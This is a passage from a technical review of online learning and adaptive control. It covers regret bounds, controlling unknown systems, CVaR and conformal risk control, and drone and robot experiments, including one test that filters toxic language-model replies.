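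Gradient descent does far better in this example. If it starts at 0, it loses nothing until the wind changes, then needs about 71 steps to cross to 1 and loses about 35 on the way. But the step size shrinks over time, so a learner that has been running longer takes longer to cross. At 50 updates a second, a learner that has run for a minute crosses in about 1.1 seconds, and one that has run for a day needs about 42. Gibson and Acharya observe that regret-optimal methods must all slow their learning over time, either by shrinking the step size or by exploring less. This works well when conditions stay fixed, but if the machine wears out, the learner adapts most slowly when the machine is oldest.

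Dynamic regret replaces the single θ* with a sequence of choices u(1), …, u(T), which may follow the wind. No learner can match every such sequence, so the bounds depend on how much the sequence moves. The usual measure is its path length,

P = Σ |u(t) − u(t−1)|

which is zero for a fixed comparator and about DT for one that jumps across the whole set at every step. Zinkevich showed in 2003 that gradient descent with a constant step size has dynamic regret of order √T·(1 + P). According to *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2020), Zhang and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(T·(1 + P)), and found one that achieves it.

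*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) states a version with explicit constants. For a fixed step size η, the dynamic regret is at most 5D²(1 + P)/(2η) + ηTG²/2. With G = D = 1 and T = 10,000, that gives the following limits:

| Full-size changes in 10,000 steps | η chosen for that many changes | η chosen for no changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 224 | 224 |
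| 1 | 316 | 335 |
| 10 | 742 | 1,342 |
| 100 | 2,247 | 11,404 |
| 2,000 | 10,002 | 223,830 |

Two choices differ in loss by at most 1 per step here, so any learner's regret is at most 10,000, and a bound above that is vacuous. If the step size is tuned for unchanging conditions, the bound passes 10,000 before the hundredth change. With the right step size, it stays below 10,000 until the comparator makes a full-size change every five steps. In general, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains, the average regret shrinks to zero only if the path length P grows more slowly than √T, or more slowly than T with the ideal tuning. That tuning requires knowing P in advance, which is unreasonable if an adversary chooses the losses. The optimal algorithm, Ader, avoids this requirement by running many copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and giving more weight to those that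 have done well.

Path length, P, can be as large for slow wear as for sudden failures. If the best setting drifts back and forth by 0.001 a step, it covers a distance of 10 in 10,000 steps, the same as ten jumps of size 1. Theorists hoped to replace P in the regret bound with the sum of the squared movements, which is 0.01 for this drift. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that no algorithm can achieve the ideal bound based on squared movements in general.

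Adaptive regret compares the learner, over every window of τ steps, with the best fixed choice for that window alone. Strongly adaptive algorithms run learners that start at different times and shift weight to those that have recently done well. Their regret is of order √τ in every window at once, up to a logarithmic factor. If the bound is √(τ·log T), it is vacuous for windows shorter than log T, which is about nine steps when T is 10,000.

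*Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) shows that a bound on adaptive regret also limits dynamic regret. If a run of T steps is divided into windows of τ steps, each of the T/τ windows adds about √τ of regret, for a total of T/√τ. The best choice may still change within a window, which adds at most about τ·V over the whole run, where V is the sum of the largest changes in the loss function from each step to the next. Choosing τ to balance the two amounts gives a bound of about V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). If conditions change by a constant amount at every step, V grows in proportion to T and so does the bound, which then no longer guarantees that average regret approaches zero.

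The same pattern appears in target tracking. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives a method for following a target whose motion the controller has to learn. The bound on average regret shrinks as T^(−1/4) if the target's dynamics stay the same, but it stops shrinking if the number of switches in the dynamics grows in proportion to T. In the experiments, average regret fell for smooth, repetitive targets and stayed level or rose slightly for switching or random ones.

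### Nonstochastic control

All these bounds take the losses as given, whatever the learner does. In a closed loop the losses depend on earlier actions, so a fair comparator has to live with the states that its own actions would have produced. Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2020), in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, build this into the definition of regret. The system is

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

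where A and B are matrices, that is, tables of numbers. The disturbances w(t) can take any values up to a fixed size, and the costs can be any convex functions of state and action with limited slopes. The controller learns each cost function only after it has acted. The comparator is the best fixed feedback rule u = −K·x from a class of stabilising rules, run from the start against the same disturbances and costs.

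Older robust control methods guard against the worst possible disturbances, an approach Hazan and colleagues call overly pessimistic. A regret bound instead requires the controller to do nearly as well as the best fixed rule would have done under the disturbances that actually occurred. This is a stricter requirement in calm air, but it may be a weak one in a violent storm, because the aircraft may crash even under the best fixed rule.

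Gradient descent cannot simply adjust K, because the total cost is not convex in K. The one-number system from the first section shows this. With u = −k·x, z = a − k and a starting state of zero, the disturbances 1, 0 and −0.25 produce the states 1, z and z² − 0.25. If the cost is the square of the last state, it is zero at z = 0.5 and z = −0.5 but 0.0625 at z = 0, halfway between them, whereas a convex function never rises between two of its lowest points.

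The remedy is the disturbance-action controller,

u(t) = −K·x(t) + M₁·w(t−1) + … + M_H·w(t−H)

Here K is a fixed stabilising rule, and the learner adjusts only the matrices M₁ to M_H, which set the response to each of the last H disturbances. If it knows A and B, it can calculate each disturbance exactly from the state that followed. In the example, with H = 2, the last state becomes z² + z·M₁ + M₂ − 0.25. Since K fixes z, this state is linear in M₁ and M₂, so a convex cost of the state is also convex in M₁ and M₂. The same holds for systems of any size.

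Ordinary gradient descent does not account for the effect of past settings on the present state. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online Control*, Agarwal, Hazan and Singh (2019) describe a learner that calculates what the cost would have been if the current M had been used for the last H steps, then applies gradient descent to that surrogate cost. The surrogate stays close to the real cost because K makes the effects of old disturbances fade and because M changes slowly.

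For a known system, this gives regret of order √T·log T against adversarial disturbances. Agarwal and colleagues improve the rate to log⁷T when the disturbances are random and independent and the costs are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Ignoring constants, log⁷T is about 5.6 million at T = 10,000, where √T is 100, and it falls below √T only after about 10²⁴ steps. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but this theorem is no reason to expect that on a real machine.

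When A and B are unknown, the controller of Hazan and colleagues first adds random pushes of ±1 to the stabilising rule's actions for about T^(2/3) steps. It estimates the matrices by correlating the pushes with later states, which averages out the disturbances. Ordinary least squares, which fits the next state directly to the current state and action, can settle on wrong values here. After T^(2/3) steps the error in the estimates is around T^(−1/3). Acting on them for the remaining steps adds regret of about T × T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3), so the total regret is also of order T^(2/3). The argument requires the adversary to fix all its disturbances before the run starts, because an opponent that saw the random pushes and reacted to them could distort the estimates.

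In *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, Xu (2026) drops several assumptions for known systems. The comparators can be any N policies, including neural networks. The algorithm simulates the path each policy would have followed, forms a weighted average of the paths, and steers the machine along it. Its regret is the regret of choosing the path plus a penalty for moving the machine each time the path changes. If the paths stay within a bounded distance of one another and the penalty for moving between them is bounded, the regret is of order √(T·log N), and no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

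Xu's method also applies to systems that no controller can stabilise. In some load-balancing networks, for example, controls can shift the load but not change its total, so no controller can bring the whole state to zero. The total is the same on every path, so it cancels out of the comparison. Regret can therefore be low even if the part of the state that the controls cannot affect grows without limit. Regret is still a sensible measure of decisions, but low regret does not show that the network is safe to depend on.

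### Starting without a stabilising controller

Hazan and colleagues give the learner a stabilising rule K at the outset. In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) study a learner without one, which must learn on a single run, without resets or a simulator. They prove that for any algorithm there is a linear system on which the regret is at least 2^Ω(L), which is at least exponential in L. L measures the system's size as the sum of the number of state variables, the number of controls multiplied by the steps needed to steer the state to zero, and bounds on the size of the matrices, the slope of the costs and the difficulty of steering.

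As a rough illustration, separate from the proof, suppose an unstable machine's state doubles at every step while the learner identifies one direction of its behaviour per step. The state grows about a thousandfold before the controller can act sensibly if there are 10 directions to identify, and about a billionfold if there are 30.

The proof uses a random d × d matrix A and lets the controller push on every state variable directly. The controller learns how A acts only on directions the state has already taken, so each step adds a random component to the state that no algorithm could have predicted or cancelled. With high probability, the squared size of this component at least doubles at each of the first d/8 steps, which makes the total cost at least 2^(d/8 − 1) even without any disturbance. A controller that knew A would cancel the motion immediately.

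For d = 800 that is about 6 × 10²⁹. For a drone with 12 state variables the same formula gives only 1.4, and the proof also requires d to be large. The theorem rules out a general method that keeps regret low on every large unknown system, but it implies very little about small machines. The thrown drone in the first section could take 450 milliseconds to identify its motors partly because a falling drone gains speed steadily instead of doubling it at every step.

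Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm whose start-up cost nearly matches the lower bound. Its regret then grows as T^(2/3), or as √T for strongly convex costs. The algorithm identifies the system by applying exponentially large inputs, so that their effects far exceed those of any disturbance. No motor could deliver such inputs, and Chen and Hazan left open whether smaller ones could achieve the same regret.

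Later work shows that the number of unstable directions can matter more than the total number of directions. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, learn only the part of the system that grows by itself. If k of the n directions are unstable, their method needs roughly k observations, under some further assumptions. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, extend the idea to noisy systems and prove that their controller stabilizes the system before the state exceeds 2^O(k·log n). Earlier methods let the state reach about 2ⁿ. For n = 100 and k = 2, ignoring constants, the state stays below about 10,000 instead of reaching 10³⁰. This is consistent with Chen and Hazan's result, because about 39 of every 40 directions in their random systems are unstable.

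Underactuated systems, in which the controls act directly on only some of the state variables, can be hard to learn to control for another reason. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows that the controls can affect the remaining variables so weakly that the number of observations needed to find a stabilising controller grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### When low regret implies stability

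The first section described an unstable loop that satisfies a regret bound because later costs count for less and less. Karapetyan and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. They measure regret against the best sequence of actions in hindsight. Their condition on regret is surprisingly loose, since regret may grow in proportion to T, as long as the same limit holds for every disturbance up to a fixed size. Each step's cost must also be at least a fixed multiple of the squared state, and some stabilising controller must exist.

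The one-number system shows why this is enough. Suppose that a − k = 1, so the loop neither reduces nor amplifies an error, and that the disturbance is a constant w. After t steps the state is t·w, and the sum of its squares grows as w²T³/3. A stabilising controller would lose an amount proportional to T, and the best sequence in hindsight loses no more than that. The regret therefore grows as T³ and eventually exceeds any limit proportional to T. For a fixed linear rule on a fixed linear system, regret is at most proportional to T if and only if the loop is stable.

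However, Karapetyan and colleagues require a rule that does not depend on past states or actions, which excludes every learner that updates from its own data. They leave adaptive policies to future work. A weaker conclusion holds for learners. Suppose that the loss at each step is at least the squared state, that the comparator's total loss over 10,000 steps is at most 10,000, and that the regret is at most 150. The squared state then averages at most 1.015, but a single state could still reach 100, which would destroy many machines.

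Some designs have separate proofs of stability and a regret bound. *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (2023) studies a method that tries out candidate controllers, some of which may be destabilising. It proves a regret bound and also that the total size of the states stays within a fixed multiple of the total disturbance, plus a constant. *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (2023) studies controllers that plan a short way ahead and replan at every step. It finds that the loop remains stable when they plan to minimise worst-case regret.

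Gibson and Acharya's contrast between assumed and proved boundedness, described in the first section, is also an objection to using regret bounds in control. The gradient-descent bound assumes that the slope of the loss never exceeds a constant G. Take the one-number system with a = 2, a starting state of 1 and an initial estimate of zero, and let the loss be half the squared prediction error. If the learner has not corrected its estimate within ten steps, the state is 1,024 and the slope of the loss is about two million. No G fixed in advance covers such a run, so the theorem, though true, does not apply to a machine that might be unstable.

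The objection is fair to many papers that apply regret bounds to control. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) assumes a stable system and argues that this loses little generality, because a designer could first choose a stabilising feedback. That is true only if the designer knows the system well enough to choose one. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves dynamic regret of order T^(3/4) for a walking robot's controller, assuming that the estimated systems are stable. Its bound also has a term for unmodelled noise, and this term grows in proportion to T if the noise stays the same size. The objection has less force against Hazan and colleagues. They assume a stabilising rule but then prove limits on the state, and Chen and Hazan have calculated how much performance can suffer without that assumption. Gibson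 and Acharya concede that their own stability proof covers only a simple model without an adversary.

*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) in effect answers Gibson and Acharya by proving global stability before it considers regret, the order they ask for. Its algorithm needs no initial stabilising controller. The paper then adds exploration and shows that, with high probability, regret grows as √T apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound still applies, so on a system as hard as Chen and Hazan's, the constants in the regret bound must include the start-up cost.

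### Nonlinear systems

Real machines are nonlinear, and most regret bounds for nonlinear systems still rely on stability assumptions. Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, proved the first such bound that holds after a finite time. They assume that the dynamics are known except for a disturbance that enters through the same channels as the controls, so the right action could cancel it. The expected regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and an input delay of k steps raises it to k√T. The regret analysis needs limits on the state, which come from classical stability theory. *On the Regret of Recursive Methods for Discrete-Time Adaptive Control* (2024) studies a similar problem and assumes bounds on the features, the known functions of the state that the learner combines to model the disturbance.

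*Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) shows that regret can grow as slowly as log T if the optimal policy moves the system enough to identify its unknown parameters. A robot that walks over varied ground may meet this condition, but a drone whose best policy is to hover in still air probably does not.

A forecast of the reference path can replace some of this information. *Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2026) covers nonlinear systems that become exactly linear when described with a suitable set of extra variables, though few machines have such an exact description. The dynamic regret grows in proportion to T but shrinks exponentially as the forecast extends further ahead. If each additional step removed a tenth of the remaining regret, a 50-step forecast would leave about half a percent of the original.

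*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* is the most direct answer to Gibson and Acharya for nonlinear systems. It assumes neither bounded signals nor persistent excitation, and the parameter estimates need not converge to the true values. At each step, the controller fits a model to all past data by least squares, then chooses the action that makes the model's predicted output match the target. Regret here is the sum of squared prediction errors, excluding noise, along the path the machine actually follows. The bound on this sum depends on how large the signals have been, so the proof need not assume in advance that they stay bounded. The prediction errors are too small relative to the signals to keep them growing, so the signals stay bounded on average over time, although single peaks may be higher.

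The theorem assumes that the true parameter lies in a known bounded set, that some action can always bring the prediction to the target, and that the inputs do not grow while the outputs stay small. It also assumes that the difference between any two candidate models grows at most in proportion to the signals. Without such a limit, some families of models contain systems that no controller can stabilise. Common neural networks satisfy this growth condition.

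A counterexample shows why the bounded set matters. The plant responds normally except in a narrow anomaly near state zero, whose location the learner does not know. At each step the learner adopts an estimate that places the anomaly at the current state, where it has no data yet, and doubles its input to compensate. There is no anomaly there, so the state doubles, and the learner then moves its estimate of the anomaly to the new state. Each estimate fits all past data with zero error, yet the state after t steps is 2^t. If the parameter must stay in a bounded set, the learner eventually runs out of untested places to put the anomaly.

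The remaining difficulty for a machine that changes is the estimator. At every step, it must come close to the best possible fit to the entire history, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. It also assumes one fixed parameter and weights old and new data equally. In the simplest case, where the data are equally informative before and after a fault, a controller that had flown for a day before the fault would need another day for its estimate to move halfway to the new value.

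## How can a learner limit rare but severe losses?

A regret bound limits the learner's total loss relative to a benchmark, so one crash with a loss of 100 counts the same as a hundred scrapes with a loss of 1 each. An operator who can repair scrapes but cannot replace the machine needs a measure that distinguishes these two cases, and a learning rule that keeps that measure low.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

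Suppose a robot loses nothing in 95 of 100 runs, but it loses 10 in each of four runs and 100 in the last one. Its mean loss is 1.4, far below the loss in any of the five bad runs.

Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 5% level is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed in at least 95% of runs. Here it is zero, because 95 of the 100 runs lost nothing. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs. Those five runs lost 140 in total, so the CVaR is 28. If the worst run had lost 1,000, the CVaR would be 208, but the VaR would still be zero because it does not measure how large the losses above it are.

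With a finished record, anyone can compute CVaR by sorting the losses. A learner has to act before the record is finished, and one new large loss can push a middling one out of the tail, so each run's contribution depends on all the others. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids the sorting. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, build on it:

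CVaR = the minimum over c of [c + (average of (R − c)₊)/(1 − β)]

R is the loss, and (R − c)₊ is the amount by which R exceeds c, or zero if it does not. The tail fraction 1 − β is 0.05 here, so dividing by it means multiplying by 20. With c = 0, the formula gives 20 × 1.4 = 28. With c = 10, only the worst run exceeds c, by 90, so the average excess is 0.9 and the formula gives 10 + 18 = 28. Any c between 0 and 10 also gives 28, and any other c gives more, such as 36 at c = 20. The smallest c that reaches the minimum is the VaR.

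For a fixed c, the expression is an average with one term per run, and it is convex in c. A learner can therefore update after each run and find c with the gradient methods of the previous section.

When every failure causes the same loss and failures are rarer than the tail fraction, CVaR equals the mean loss divided by the tail fraction, so a limit on CVaR is just a stricter limit on the mean. CVaR is useful when losses differ in severity.

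### Adaptive conformal inference

Methods for limiting rare, severe losses grew out of conformal prediction, which addresses the simpler problem of controlling how often a prediction is wrong. It puts a margin around a model's forecast. For example, a robot that forecasts where a pedestrian will be can use its past errors to draw a region just wide enough to have contained 90% of past outcomes. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the region will contain the next outcome about 90% of the time. This guarantee fails in changing conditions, because the order then carries information.

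Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the margin as they go:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the working level at step t, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. The region is wide enough to have contained a fraction 1 − α(t) of past outcomes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next region. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

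After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γ·T)

The total gap between target and actual misses stays bounded for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. When the working level drops below zero, the region covers everything, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. When the level exceeds 1, the region is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so its overall change is never much more than 1. Each step changes the level by γ·(α − err(t)), so the total gap equals that overall change divided by γ.

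With a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%. After 10,000 steps, which take just over three minutes at 50 updates a second, it must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%.

The bound does not depend on the quality of the forecasts. Even with worthless forecasts, the rule meets its target by using regions that cover everything on most steps and almost nothing on the rest. A correct miss rate is therefore no evidence that the regions are useful for planning.

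Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily forecasts of stock-price volatility. Over two-year windows, coverage stayed within the range chance alone would produce around the 90% target, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when a fixed margin failed badly. They plot four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed margin clearly failed on them, and report that the adaptive rule did well on all twelve.

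### Conformal decision theory

A robot that must stay out of every predicted region can be needlessly cautious. One bad forecast about a distant pedestrian widens all the regions and may leave the robot no way through. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the regions and tune the caution of the action itself. If λ(t) sets how bold the action is, and ℓ(t) is the loss that follows, on a scale from 0 to 1, the update is

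λ(t+1) = λ(t) + γ·(α − ℓ(t))

where α is now the target for the average loss. The next action is bolder after a loss below the target and more cautious after one above it.

In adaptive conformal inference one setting can never miss, because the region can always cover everything. Actions have no such setting in general, so Lekeufack and colleagues have to assume one. They require the family of decision rules to be eventually safe. This means that there is a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if the robot stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, its average loss over those steps is within the target, whatever happens around it. Earlier proofs required K = 1, which a moving robot cannot satisfy if it needs several steps to swerve or brake. If the first setting is not far below λ_safe, the average loss after t steps (for t of at least K) is at most

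α + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/γ + K)/t

For example, if the robot starts 1 unit above the safe setting, with γ = 0.1 and K = 20, the extra term is 30/t, or 0.03 after 1,000 steps.

Limiting rare but severe losses depends on whether a safe setting exists. Stopping is not always safe for a wheeled robot, because in the simulations pedestrians sometimes ran into a robot that had stopped. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all. Lekeufack and colleagues say that showing a safe setting exists takes knowledge of the particular application.

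The main test used overhead video of pedestrians on the Stanford campus. A simulated robot had to cross one busy scene while the controller adjusted how much weight the robot's planner gave to keeping clear of people. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. The pedestrians came from a recording, so they could not step aside for the robot.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
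|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | yes |
| Avoids predicted regions, step size 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.8 m | no |
| Conformal controller, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | no |
| Always cautious | never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | no |

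With a step size of 100 or more, the conformal controller avoided collisions and arrived well before the planner that avoided predicted regions, which collided at all three step sizes tried. That is a good result for a one-line rule, but meeting the 2 m target does not explain it. With a step size of 50, the controller met the target comfortably but still hit someone. The planner that ignored people also met the target, with a larger average distance than any run of the conformal controller. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the planner reacts when someone comes near, which the theorem does not cover. A single scene is too little evidence to show which step size would be safe elsewhere.

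The rule is better suited to the simulated factory, where a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and the controller adjusts the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at 5%. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the failure rate never exceeded 5%. The controller did as well as a fixed speed chosen with full knowledge of the failure rates. In this setting, losses are frequent and minor, and the robot observes them immediately.

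Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, use the same update to tighten or loosen a safety filter's constraint. Their loss measures the gap between the constraint computed from predicted paths and the one computed from the paths people actually took. They state that bounding the average gap does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions. In one scene, they tried five targets for the average loss, and it came within 0.014 of the target each time. From the strictest target to the loosest, the robot was in collision for 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 video frames.

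The robot in that scene spent 14 frames in collision without learning and 13 with perfect predictions. Huriot and Sibai explain that the robot did not exactly follow the velocity the filter chose. A stricter target helped because the extra distance also compensated for those tracking errors, but the guarantee covers only prediction errors.

### Controlling CVaR online

The updates so far control averages, because the individual errors add up to the total change in the setting. CVaR is not a sum of separate losses, so the same argument fails. Chen and colleagues restore it with the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. Alongside the setting λ(t), their learner keeps a running guess c(t) at where the tail begins. After observing the loss R(t), it computes

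s(t) = c(t) + (R(t) − c(t))₊/(1 − β)

and makes two updates. The outer update is conformal decision theory with s(t) in place of the loss:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) − γ·(s(t) − α)

The inner update sets the next c to the value that would have minimized the total of s so far plus a penalty for distance from the middle of the range of possible losses. The algorithm sets the size of the penalty from the data, so nobody has to tune a step size for c.

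When CVaR covers the worst 5% of losses, s(t) multiplies any part of a loss above c by twenty, so one severe loss makes the next action much more cautious. The inner update adjusts c to prevent excessive caution. CVaR is the minimum average of s(t) over all values of c, so a poorly chosen c makes s(t) too large on average, and the outer update then makes the system more cautious than the target requires.

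Chen and colleagues prove that, over T steps,

CVaR ≤ α + C/√T

for any sequence of bounded losses, even if an adversary sees each λ(t) before choosing the loss. For an average loss, the extra term shrinks as 1/T. Running a hundred times longer therefore cuts it a hundredfold for the mean but only tenfold for CVaR. They call this the price of nonlinearity. The learner has to locate the edge of the tail from losses that are uncommon by definition, and 10,000 steps contain only 500 examples of the worst 5%. They also prove that no algorithm for choosing c can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T.

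The constant C is large. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the constants in the proofs make the main term about 114/√T for the worst 5%. After 10,000 steps that is 1.14, more than the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. Getting the bound within 0.1 of the target takes about 1.3 million steps, or more than seven hours at 50 updates a second. For the worst 15%, the fraction used in most of the published tests, C is about 15 and the same precision takes about 23,000 steps. Actual performance may be far better than either bound.

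The proof also assumes a strong form of eventual safety, in which the loss drops to its lowest possible value as soon as λ falls below its normal range. A text filter can meet this condition by blocking every reply, but few vehicles have an equivalent action.

Neither test involved a robot. In the first, a small language model, Llama 3.2-3B, replied to prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. A deliberately biased classifier scored the replies, and the controller blocked those that scored above the threshold λ(t). A second classifier, standing in for human raters, supplied the true toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The target was a CVaR of 0.1 over the worst 15% of rounds. This is looser than it sounds, because it would allow 1.5% of rounds to have the highest possible toxicity if all the others scored zero. In the published plots, the realised CVaR settles near the target whether the mix of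 replies stays the same, becomes steadily more toxic or jumps in toxicity, though it fluctuates more in the last two cases. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples kept toxicity well below the target, but it blocked far more replies than necessary.

The second test split a portfolio each day between the S&P 500 share index and ten-year US Treasury bonds, using data from 1991 to 2025. The target CVaR was 0.01, an average loss of about 1% on the worst 15% of days. Over rolling 180-day windows, the CVaR stayed close to the target, rising modestly around the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the turbulence after 2020. The controller responded to losses by cutting the share of stocks, with the largest cuts during the 2008 and post-2020 episodes. Bonds can also fall in value, so holding no stocks does not give the lowest possible loss, and the theorem does not strictly cover this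 test.

The benefit over a fixed allocation is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues report realised CVaR mainly in plots and give incompatible accounts of the fixed allocation of 1991–2001. In the main text, they describe it as overly cautious, with risk well below the target, but in an appendix they write that its risk grew until it exceeded the target.

### Learning a disturbance bound in flight

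A controller can also learn how large disturbances tend to be and allow for them before it acts. Akella, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disturbances Online for Risk-Aware Control*, did this on a real drone with less than a minute of flight data. Their Surface-at-Risk gives the VaR of the disturbance at every position the drone can occupy. The value may be higher near the ground, for example, where air from the rotors bounces back.

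The controller uses a simple model in which the drone moves at exactly the commanded velocity. Every 0.02 seconds, the software compares the position this model predicts with the measured one, and the distance between them is one sample of the disturbance. From each batch of 60 samples, the software keeps the largest and adds a fixed margin. It then fits a smooth surface to these values by Gaussian process regression, a method that also estimates the uncertainty of the fit at each point.

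The largest of 60 samples is a sensible choice because at least one of them is likely to reach the 5% VaR for its position. If the samples are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95.4%. The margin is meant to extend this to the other positions in the batch.

The 2.46 kg drone flew on a safety tether past a series of waypoints. On the first lap it used the basic controller, with a limit of about 10 seconds per waypoint. On later laps, the controller also had to counter disturbances up to the size given by the learned surface. Akella and colleagues flew the drone 15 cm above the ground, then through climbs and descents in still air, in a 0.6 m/s crosswind and in a 2 m/s crosswind. With the learned surface, the drone finished the path at least twice as fast in all four cases, and up to five times as fast close to the ground.

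The real flights showed large gains in speed, but Akella and colleagues do not report how often the disturbance exceeded the learned surface on later laps, which would test the claim about risk. They also do not report how many times they repeated each flight. The basic controller made no allowance for disturbances, so a simpler correction might also have helped. Disturbances would exceed even a perfect surface at the 5% level two or three times a second at this sampling rate, and VaR does not limit how large they can be.

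The theorem behind the method has demanding assumptions. The VaR must not change by more than the chosen margin between positions within 1 m of each other in the flights near the ground, or within 3 m in the others. Akella and colleagues checked this only on the data they had collected. The surface must also be smooth to a known degree. The calculation for the largest of 60 samples assumes they are independent, although samples 0.02 seconds apart often come from the same gust.

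The guaranteed probability also falls with each added batch, because the theorem requires every batch to succeed. A full minute of data makes 50 batches, so the probability is 0.954⁵⁰, or about 9%. Splitting the same minute into 20 batches of 150 samples would raise the probability to about 99% but leave fewer points for fitting the surface.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) compares a learned disturbance bound with an assumed worst case on the same drone flight path. With the learned bound, the system relied on its backup controller less often, so the learning controller could collect more training data. But the worst-case bound can allow for a gust stronger than any the drone has met, which a bound fitted to recent flights cannot do unless someone adds a margin.

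### Limits of the guarantees

The conformal guarantees hold on average over time, so they still allow a long run of errors. Suppose an adversary makes every forecast exactly right for 1,800 steps of adaptive conformal inference, with the numbers used above. The working level rises to 1 and the region shrinks to nothing. The adversary can then cause 223 misses in a row before the region grows wide enough to cover everything. The overall miss rate is 11%, close to the 10% target. At 50 updates a second, that is 36 seconds without a miss followed by more than four seconds in which every prediction region is wrong. CVaR has a similar weakness, because the worst 5% of steps may all be consecutive.

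Gibbs and Candès argue that nobody can improve much on their long-run bound without assuming something about the quality of the starting level. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), addresses the objection about averages by bounding errors over short periods. It limits how far the working level can be from the one that would give the right miss rate at that moment, without requiring advance knowledge of how fast conditions will change. The result assumes that the miss rate varies smoothly with the working level. This is an improvement when conditions change gradually, but after a sudden change the learner still has to make some errors before it can detect the change.

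The learner must also observe each loss. A robot may never detect how close it came to a cyclist that its cameras missed, and a company that filters chatbot replies would need someone to rate each reply. Designers usually replace the loss with a quantity that sensors can measure at every step, such as distance, so that the controller gets a warning long before a collision.

The stand-in measure has to track the harm, however. In the pedestrian test, average distance did not, and a tail measure would not have been enough either. The planner that avoided predicted regions, with a step size of 0.1, collided even though it was more than 2.28 m from the nearest person 95% of the time. In the conformal controller's collision-free runs, that distance was only about 1.7 m. A collision lasts a few video frames, so even a measure based on the worst 5% of frames can fail to reveal it.

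The most serious objection to using conformal rules on physical machines is that they all become more cautious only after a loss, and a drone that has crashed has no later steps over which to bring its average loss down. Starting at the safe setting helps, since it reduces the extra term in the bound for conformal decision theory to K/t. But as long as losses stay below the target, the rule keeps making the actions bolder. If an operator sets the target at one crash per thousand flights, the controller will tend to crash about that often. These rules are therefore better suited to losses that a system can recover from, with a safety filter or some other fixed protection against the rest.

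Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that chooses the setting before operation, from n recorded or simulated trials. It takes the boldest setting whose average loss over those trials is at most α − (1 − α)/n. This guarantees an expected loss of at most α on the next run, provided that run is exchangeable with the trials. The method avoids learning from live accidents, but limiting rare losses requires a great deal of data. For a limit of 1%, the threshold is negative with fewer than 99 trials, so no setting qualifies. With exactly 99, a setting qualifies only if it has no loss in any trial. A limit of one in a million requires about a million trials.

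## How can a machine explore without leaving the region where it is safe?

Conformal rules react only after a loss, so if a single crash would destroy a machine, it needs another way to rule out dangerous actions before taking them. It must also try unfamiliar actions to learn what they do.

### Caution and probing

Feldbaum introduced dual control, the combination of steering and probing described in the first section, in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an ordinary adaptive controller uses only past observations, while a dual controller also takes into account the observations that its next action will make possible.

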